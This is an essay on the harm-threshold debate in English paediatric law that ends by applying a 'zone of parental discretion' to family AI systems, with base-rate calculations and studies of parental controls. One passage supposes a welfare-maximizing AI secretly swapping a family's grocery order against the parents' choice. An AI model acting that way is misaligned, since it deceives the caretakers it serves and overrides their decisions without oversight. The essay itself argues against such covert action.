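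Their main authority was the case of Ashya King, a five-year-old with a brain tumor. In 2014 his parents removed him from a hospital in Southampton and took him to Spain because they wanted proton beam therapy instead of conventional radiotherapy. Police arrested them there. By the time of the hearing, everyone had agreed on a treatment plan, and Mr Justice Baker approved it. He added that the state had "no business interfering" with parents' decisions unless inadequate care was causing the child significant harm or was likely to.

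The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Justice McFarlane held that Baker's remark was about the local authority's attempt to take charge of Ashya, not about a choice between treatments. The facts also differed, since proton therapy was an established treatment, while the evidence showed no benefit to Charlie from nucleoside therapy. McFarlane said that a judge must decide what is best for the child without first applying any other "factor or filter," including whether the parents' view is reasonable.

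When the parents asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, their lawyers said that the Court of Appeal had misunderstood their argument. They said the two categories depended on whether there was a deadlock that a court had to resolve, not on whether the alternative treatment would work. The Supreme Court refused permission without discussing the categories directly. But Lady Hale said that parents could not insist on treatment "by anyone" if it was not in their child's best interests, which rules out Category 2. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that national courts could take this approach.

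The hospital's lawyers had argued that a harm threshold would create a zone of decisions in which courts could not protect a vulnerable child until the risk became serious enough. Without a threshold, judges could still decline to hear trivial disputes. This is a fair point about children who would be somewhat worse off, but it leaves parents relying on judges' restraint. Auckland and Goold thought the Supreme Court had tacitly accepted the argument, and they wanted the Court to explain why the boundary should be there.

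### Objections to a legal harm test

The Court of Appeal accepted two practical objections from the barrister Katie Gollop. The first was that a harm test would bring many more cases to court, because parents would try to show that second-best therapies would do no significant harm. That might happen at first, but hospitals might stop contesting some requests once judges had made clear what counted as significant harm, so the long-term effect is hard to predict.

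Gollop's second objection concerned children who cannot benefit from treatment but may not be suffering. Guidance from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, which judges have endorsed, covers limiting treatment when a child's condition is so severe that she can gain little or nothing from continued life. If the child feels no pain, a ventilator may do her no significant harm, and a harm test could prevent a judge from allowing doctors to withdraw it. Gillam's ventilated child is in much the same position, and Gillam sees it as an advantage of the zone that doctors can follow the parents' wish. Gollop's objection is therefore persuasive only if keeping such a child alive is wrong for some reason other than suffering, or unfair to other patients.

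Gollop and her fellow barrister Sarah Pope also argue that doctors would have to call loving parents harmful just to get a hearing. Wilkinson describes the case they use, in which the mother of a severely disabled girl known as R disagreed with doctors over antibiotics. The local authority treated this as a child protection matter and obtained an interim care order, building its case from the times the mother had not accepted medical advice. R then spent six months in residential care, with limited visits from her mother, while waiting for a final hearing.

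Wilkinson replies that the local authority was asking whether R's mother was a danger to her. Under a harm test for medical disputes, a court would ask whether a particular treatment, or the lack of it, was a danger, and a ruling against a parent would be no reason to remove the child. He also doubts that parents would find "significantly harmful" much harder to hear than "not in your child's best interests." He is right that the test does not require blaming parents. But a hospital that had to prove harm would be tempted to collect evidence of the parents' failings, so the law would probably have to exclude evidence unrelated to the treatment.

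Archard and colleagues object that a harm test would conflict with what the law already requires of doctors. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court held that patients may choose between reasonable treatments and that doctors must tell them about the risks. In *McCulloch*, it held that doctors decide which treatments are reasonable. If parents could choose anything short of significant harm, doctors would come under pressure to provide treatments they did not consider reasonable.

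Criminal law raises a similar problem. Consent generally does not excuse a person who causes actual bodily harm, but "proper medical treatment" is an exception. In *R v BM*, a body modification practitioner was guilty even though his customers had agreed to let him remove an ear and a nipple and split a tongue. Archard and colleagues argue that treatment a doctor reasonably thinks is against a child's interests may not be "proper," even if the injury is too small to count as significant harm. A harm test could therefore permit an operation that still exposed the surgeon to prosecution. They accept that prosecution would be unlikely, and the argument does not apply to refusals or to withholding treatment.

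If a judge rules that a treatment is in a child's best interests, doctors who have doubts can give it knowing that an independent person thinks it is right. A ruling that the treatment would not do significant harm would reassure them much less.

### Wilkinson's compromise

These last objections are mainly to a rule that would make doctors provide whatever parents wanted, and Wilkinson does not support such a rule. He proposes a *conditional* harm threshold, which would apply only when parents request a treatment, the child's own doctors do not support it, and other suitably qualified professionals are ready to provide it along with any continuing care. The child would then receive the treatment unless it was likely to cause significant harm. Best interests would remain the test in most other disputes, including those between two parents.

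He illustrates this with parents who are terrified of a rare bleeding disorder and want an extra blood test and a second vitamin K injection for their healthy newborn. The pediatrician may refuse, because the benefit is negligible and other patients need the resources. But if the family's general practitioner agreed to provide them, the pediatrician would need to show that they were likely to cause significant harm in order to stop her, not just that the baby would be better off without them.

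Wilkinson thinks refusals need no new test because parents can take their child home. Doctors would need a care order to stop them, and the law already requires significant harm for such an order. This argument is incomplete when a child is already in the hospital, because the hospital can ask the High Court directly for a best interests decision, as the Gard case confirmed. Parents who refuse an operation could therefore lose without having put their child at risk of significant harm, while parents who found a willing doctor for a second-best operation would be protected.

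The compromise depends heavily on what "suitably qualified" means. In the case of Isaiah Haastrup, a baby with severe brain damage, Mr Justice MacDonald warned against "scouring the world for medical experts" who simply take a different view. Archard and colleagues add that doctors who hand a child over for treatment they consider unreasonable may be failing in their duty to her. If one willing doctor anywhere were enough, parents who could raise money online would have more discretion than parents who couldn't. Requiring some evidence for the treatment would help, but judges would again be deciding which medical opinions were reasonable.

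Auckland and Goold were more cautious in 2018. They thought there should arguably be some limit on when courts can intervene, but that significant harm was the wrong threshold. Culture and religion influence what people regard as harm, so hearings would become arguments about what counts as harm. *Harm is all you need?* offers some support for this from English care cases, in which judges have disagreed about whether a child's cultural background affects how serious a harm is. The best interests standard is vague too, but courts have spent decades developing a way to apply it.

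Auckland and Goold also suggested that a harm test might challenge parents' authority more directly, because a judge would have to examine the parents' decision and openly override it. Under the best interests test, the parents' views are one factor among many. This argument is less convincing, since Charlie's parents are unlikely to have felt that the court left their authority intact, and a harm test would at least give parents like them a better chance of winning.

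Dissatisfaction with such cases led Parliament to require, in the Health and Care Act 2022, a review of the causes of these disputes. The government commissioned the Nuffield Council on Bioethics to carry it out. In its 2023 report, the council acknowledged considerable debate about a significant harm test but found no compelling reason to adopt one. Archard and colleagues agree with that conclusion, though they note that the council considered the arguments only briefly. Proposals to change the law had not succeeded when they wrote in December 2023.

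### Would the judgments change?

The dispute may matter less in court than either side suggests. Victoria Butler-Cole, the barrister who observed that doctors usually go to court only over choices they strongly oppose, expects a harm test to make no material difference to judgments. She thinks judges would interpret harm broadly so that they could still resolve these cases, even when the child could feel little or nothing. McFarlane thought Francis would have said yes if asked whether Charlie was suffering significant harm, in which case Charlie's parents would have lost even under the test they argued for.

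Supporters of the harm threshold disagree about whether it permitted Charlie Gard's treatment. Diekema and two colleagues argued after the case that the threshold, correctly applied, would have permitted it. Wilkinson argued at the time that the treatment would harm Charlie. Intensive care is painful for any child who can feel it, since nurses have to suction the airway regularly and the child may feel breathless or choke. Charlie had little chance of a benefit that would outweigh this.

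Wilkinson thinks the two tests are most likely to give different answers for permanently unconscious children. If such a child feels nothing, a judge might decide that continued ventilation is not in her interests but does not harm her either. Under his compromise, her parents could then move her to another hospital. But a judge might count a loss of dignity or a prolonged death as harm. In the case of Alfie Evans, who had a devastating brain disease as a young boy, Mr Justice Hayden said that continuing futile ventilation compromised his "future dignity." If judges reasoned this way under a harm test, they might decide even these cases as they do now.

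### A refusal that moved into the zone

In The Conversation, the Melbourne team describes the case of Oshin Kiszko, a six-year-old in Western Australia with brain cancer. His doctors wanted to try curative treatment. His parents wanted only palliative care because they thought the possible benefits of treatment did not justify the side effects and the risk of long-term health problems. In March 2016 the state's Family Court ordered chemotherapy. After two more court cases, the latest judgment supported palliative care because Oshin's chance of a cure had fallen.

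His parents had wanted much the same thing throughout. By the Melbourne comparison, their refusal became more acceptable as chemotherapy became less likely to give him a long life, while it could still make him very sick. The judges did not need the zone to reach these results, but the case shows why a verdict about the zone should not be permanent. Clinicians who have obtained an order should reconsider it whenever the prognosis changes.

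When a disease progresses during a dispute, parents can sometimes bring a refusal into the zone by holding out. By then, forcing treatment on the child to punish the parents' delay would only hurt the child. Preventing this requires quick hearings and clinicians who go to court while treatment is still likely to work.

### Persuasion and delay

*‘Best interests’ in paediatric intensive care* (Birchley, Gooberman-Hill and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 14 parents, 10 doctors, eight nurses and seven ethics committee members connected with three English intensive care units. The interviews covered how people decide what is best for a critically ill child, especially when doctors want to stop treatment.

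Clinicians described persuading parents in stages, beginning with technical information. If the outlook was poor and the parents did not accept the medical plan, staff reframed it in more acceptable terms. If that failed, they explained it more starkly. Some parents welcomed the guidance, and one father praised a consultant for making decisions seem like a choice "even if it isn't a choice."

If persuasion failed, staff often waited. Staff found that parents came to accept the end of treatment when they saw their child deteriorate, for example by becoming swollen or changing color. A nurse said that parents might think their baby was doing well because the night staff had dressed him, although nothing else had changed. One doctor judged from the parents' reactions that they needed "yet another episode of intensive care" before they would be ready.

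Staff were reluctant to go to court, which they saw as slow and divisive, and one nurse thought they sometimes favored the parents' view to avoid it. Birchley and colleagues warn that this can give too little weight to what prolonged intensive care does to the child. Some delay may be kind to parents who will live with the decision for the rest of their lives. But if another week on the ventilator would seriously harm the child, the clinicians are accepting a choice outside the zone without comparing that harm with the harm of overriding the parents.

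The interviews are also relevant to Pickering's worry. A consultant may settle what happens long before a committee meets, by choosing which options to mention and how to describe them. It is uncertain how common this is, because the researchers approached 234 people to get 39 interviews, and few of the participants had direct experience of the courts.

Scholars disagree about whether Birchley's interviews show that clinicians think in terms of harm or of what is best for the child. Archard and colleagues emphasize that clinicians seldom mentioned harm explicitly and talked more about what was best for the child. Wilkinson cites the same research to support his claim that clinicians use something like a harm threshold when they decide whether to oppose parents. In *The harm threshold* (2019), Birchley accepts that the interviews partly support Wilkinson's claim but argues that the law should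 not adopt such a threshold, because the present system already takes account of parents' rights. A Swiss interview study, *Combining the best interest standard with shared decision-making in paediatrics*, found that in practice the best interests standard includes a harm threshold.

Both readings could be correct if clinicians aim for what is best but are prepared to oppose parents only over harm. Disputes about a suffering child with no hope of recovery can't show which standard leads clinicians to object, because continued treatment is both harmful and contrary to her best interests. Asking the same clinicians about an unconscious child who is on a ventilator and shows no sign of distress would reveal more. Those who apply a harm threshold should be willing to let her parents continue treatment, even if they think it would be better to stop.

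## The zone as a rule for an AI that defers to caretakers

An AI system that helps a family look after a child could face much the same choice as those clinicians. It might plan meals, help with homework or keep track of the child's medicines, and it will sometimes rate another option above the one the parents have picked. Its developer has to decide what it should do then. One answer is to use the clinical zone as a tolerance band, a range of choices within which the AI defers to the parents even when it rates another choice higher.

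### A rule with two conditions

Under this rule, the AI follows the caretaker's choice unless both of these conditions hold:

1. The expected harm of the choice to the child, compared with the best available alternative, exceeds a set limit.
2. Departing from the choice would harm the child less than following it.

The second condition is the comparison of harms from the five questions. An AI that always pursued the child's greatest welfare would apply only that condition, so it would depart from the parents' choice whenever doing so left the child even slightly better off.

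Suppose that, on the imaginary 100-point scale, a girl scores 80 with the dinners her parents have chosen and would score 85 with healthier ones. The AI orders the groceries and could swap the ingredients without telling anyone. The swap would also lower her score by perhaps one point, because her parents might find out and start a row. A welfare-maximizing AI would make the swap, since the gain is larger than the loss. An AI with a 30-point limit would order what the parents asked for. If a father told the AI to cancel his diabetic son's insulin reminders, and this left the boy 60 points worse off, both conditions would probably be met.

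The two kinds of AI would often behave alike, because opposing a child's parents usually hurts the child. They would differ most when going against the parents' wishes is easy and unlikely to be noticed. Doctors can rarely treat a child in secret, but software that handles a family's shopping or schedule could secretly change small things every day.

Nobody appears to have proposed this rule in print, so it is best understood as an application of the clinical idea. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) offers criteria for when an AI system may act paternalistically toward the person it assists. One of its examples is software that blocks scam calls for someone who chose that protection in a calmer moment. But a parent's choice affects her child, so her advance agreement can't settle what the AI may do. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* proposes accounts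 that would let parents monitor and control their children's use of AI. A zone of parental discretion would also give parents control, but only up to a limit.

Some arguments for parental discretion are weaker when an AI is already in the home. For example, the cost of inspecting kitchens hardly matters if an AI that already orders the food can check it for almost nothing. The argument from intimacy is unaffected, since a mother who knows that software is grading her dinners is still being inspected during family meals. This argument is probably the best reason to give an AI a tolerance band.

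Setting the limit is also harder for a developer than for a hospital. Clinicians can judge "significant harm" case by case, but a company that builds a limit into a product for millions of families would repeat any mistake in that limit in every home. The limit would also have to give extra weight to small chances of death.

### What the AI may do about a bad choice

"Departing" from a parent's choice can mean anything from offering advice to taking control. The AI has to apply the second condition to each response separately, because a suggestion does a family very little harm and a visit from a social worker may do a great deal.

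| Response | Clinical counterpart | Could the zone license it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Accepting a suboptimal choice | Yes, inside the zone |
| Advise | Recommending another option | Yes, inside or outside |
| Decline to help | Refusing to perform a requested operation | Yes, outside; inside, only for a stronger reason than that another option is better |
| Alert a responsible person | Referring the case to a child protection agency or a court | Yes, outside, if the alert would do less harm than silence |
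| Act against the caretaker | Treating the child without permission | No, not on the AI's own authority |

The last row is based on medical practice, where doctors who judge a parent's refusal to be outside the zone must still take the dispute to a court. An AI that made the same judgment would at most have a reason to take the matter to someone with authority over it. For an AI, the nearest equivalent to a doctor's emergency treatment is calling an ambulance, which is still an alert because people then decide what to do.

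Even a very accurate AI would still need a court, because courts do more than estimate harm. They hear the parents, give reasons and allow appeals, and a family can hold them to account. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, notes that when institutions use AI to assess child-protection risk, the child may have no meaningful way to challenge the result. It also describes a tendency to blame the nearest human, such as a parent or teacher, for the failures of a system they did not choose or design. An AI that overruled parents by itself would create both problems, however accurate its predictions were.

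Declining to help can come close to acting against a parent. Suppose the AI runs the diabetic boy's insulin pump and his father orders it to stop the insulin. If the AI declines, the insulin keeps flowing, but the father can still switch off the pump by hand, so he keeps control over his son's treatment. If the AI also locked the pump, it would take that control away. A developer might defend locking the pump against a few deadly instructions, but the justification would have to come from law or medical regulation, as it does for doctors in an emergency.

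### Flagging a million families

The AI has to detect that a choice is outside the zone before it can decline or alert anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a million families use the system, 0.1% of them make such a choice, and the detector is right about 95% of the families who do and 95% of those who don't. That accuracy would be high for a question on which ethics committees disagree.

| | Choice outside the zone | Choice inside the zone | Total |
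|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |

The detector flags about 50,900 families, but only 950 of those flags (under 2%) are correct, because families inside the zone far outnumber those outside it.

The harm these mistakes do depends on what the AI does after it flags a family. If it makes a suggestion, 49,950 families get a message they did not need, but if it reports them to a child protection agency, those same families may face an investigation. Overruling every flagged family would do more good than harm only if it helped a correctly flagged child at least 53 times as much as it hurt a wrongly flagged one. The AI's estimate of expected harm therefore has to include the chance that it has misread the family.

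The same detector's flags would be right far more often in a hospital, where ethics consultants see only the cases referred to them. If 200 of 1,000 referred cases were outside the zone, the detector would correctly flag 190 of those 200 and wrongly flag 40 of the other 800, so about 83% of its flags would be right.

Human review would help a system that screens everyone. If reviewers were also right 95% of the time and their mistakes were independent of the detector's, they would confirm about 3,400 of the 50,900 flags, and just over a quarter of the confirmed flags would be correct. That might justify phoning the family, but hardly overruling it. In practice, the reviewers would probably share some of the detector's mistakes because they would be reading the same messages.

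An AI that watches a family every day has many chances to flag it wrongly. If the AI assessed 20 separate decisions a year, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would wrongly flag about 64% of ordinary families at least once. The real figure could be lower, because errors are rarely independent.

### What parents and experts want

Research on children's AI has mostly dealt with alerts to parents, which are very different from reports about parents. A father who is alerted that his daughter has asked a chatbot about self-harm knows more and still decides what to do. Overruling him would take that decision away. Even so, the daughter may not have wanted him to know what she told the chatbot.

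Experts and parents disagree about when to send such alerts. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), Yu, Cao and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States, five of them in a pilot. The main study had eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Each reviewed four excerpts from chats donated by users aged 13 to 21 of Character.ai, where people talk to invented characters.

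The experts generally wanted to alert parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. Many of the parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing role-play. Parents tended to react to a single worrying message, while experts looked for a pattern over time. Some experts feared that constant oversight would stop teenagers from confiding in anyone, and they doubted that every parent would respond well. The sample was small and self-selected. Yu and colleagues also put experts who were parents in the expert group, so the study did not simply compare people with and without children.

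Raising the threshold for an alert gives a teenager more privacy from her parents, while raising the harm limit in a tolerance band gives her parents more freedom from outsiders. Someone could consistently want both to be high, or only one, so the experts' higher alert threshold does not mean they would give parents more discretion.

Parents' own rules are a more direct test of deference. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. In a 45-minute session, the parents reviewed as many of 12 simulated exchanges as they could. In one exchange, a child asks how to reach a social platform that the school has blocked. The chatbot advises against getting around the block and suggests that the child wait until after school and use the platform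 at home. Parents objected to that suggestion.

Five parents said a chatbot should not suggest ways around rules, and 10 wanted it to send the child to parents or family for guidance. Twenty wanted alerts about flagged activity, and 13 wanted full transcripts. Driscoll and colleagues chose exchanges that seemed realistic and had divided an earlier group of parents, so these counts do not indicate how often an ordinary chat would worry a parent.

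A tolerance band supports the parents' objection. A ban on social media is unlikely to do their daughter serious harm, so the AI should not help her evade it, even if it thinks the ban is too strict. It may tell her parents that it disagrees. A rule against telling anyone how she got her bruises would be outside the zone, and the AI should not help enforce it.

Disagreements about values are harder to handle. Yu and colleagues point out that experts may find it supportive when a chatbot affirms a teenager's attraction to the same sex, while more conservative parents may find the same reply harmful. One expert suggested that the chatbot could ask what the teenager's family thinks. This acknowledges the parents without taking their side, but the question could be painful for a teenager who is hiding these feelings from them. The AI would still need a measure of harm that does not simply copy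 the parents' values, for the same reason that parents can't be the only judges of harm in a hospital.

Parents of younger children also want to set the boundaries. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour et al., 2026) reports interviews with a convenience sample of 10 American parents, nine of whom had graduate or professional degrees. Five were generally against their children using AI for pretend play. Even parents who saw some benefit wanted controls, and one asked for an alert if the child strayed from the agreed story. Parents interviewed for *PACEE* (2025), a paper on AI that helps parents teach young children about emotions, also saw themselves as the primary decision-makers and were wary of systems that overstepped.

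These studies give developers good reason to let parents set rules. They help much less in deciding when an AI should stop deferring to parents, because the interviews were about what children might do with an AI rather than how the AI should respond to a parent's harmful instruction. The researchers also did not interview children, who might set different limits.

### The controls that developers offer

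Many existing controls let parents decide whether and when a child may use AI but give them little say in how it answers the child. According to Driscoll and colleagues, who drew on company documents from 2025, parents can switch Google's Gemini on or off for a child through Family Link, block Apple's AI features through Screen Time, and block Microsoft's Copilot through Family Safety. Amazon lets them limit content and time on its Alexa+ Kids service.

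The rule works only if the system detects that it is dealing with a child. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates media for families, judged xAI's chatbot Grok unsafe for teens, partly because it was poor at identifying users under 18.

OpenAI offers more detailed controls. It launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026 and automatically places users in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Parents who link their account to their child's can manage some settings and choose quiet hours. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents can't read the conversations and receive safety notices only in limited situations. Either the parent or the teen can end the link at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teen does so, according to *Introducing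 parental controls*.

The notices cover suicide, self-harm, violence and, since August, eating disorders. Jackson (2025), in *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*, reported that when the system launched in 2025, software flagged worrying exchanges and passed them to specially trained staff. As described, the system is close to the experts' crisis-only threshold.

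In tests, it often failed to meet even that threshold. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posed as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent. They wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert. On another account, 251 messages that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis referral produced two alerts.

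Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. The company told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but Common Sense Media replied that some of the new accounts had been linked for longer. The lack of alerts on those accounts is the strongest evidence of a problem. The total of two alerts from 251 messages is weaker evidence, since a parent may need only one, although neither alert included the time of the conversation. OpenAI could catch more crises by lowering the threshold, but it would probably send more false alarms too.

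Parents can also set Study Hours, during which new chats open in a mode that gives hints instead of answers. The testers found that a teenager could delete the tag "@study" from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI's help pages accurately describe Study Hours as a setting for how new chats start. An AI with a tolerance band would keep giving hints after the tag was deleted, even if it predicted that the teenager would learn just as much from full answers, because the parents' rule is harmless.

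Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* warns that parental controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. Teenagers whose parents have not linked an account still get the teen version, but no one receives alerts about them. An AI that defers to caretakers would need default rules for these teenagers, and its developer would have to write them.

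In other families the linked parent is the danger. One teenager the testers invented, 14-year-old Amara, asked ChatGPT for help planning her suicide and warned that her abusive father would kill her if it contacted him. She could die if the AI alerted no one, or if it alerted her father. The second condition therefore applies to alerts as well. If the AI had reason to believe her, it should try to reach a crisis counselor or a child protection worker instead, though a system that can alert only the linked parent can't do this.
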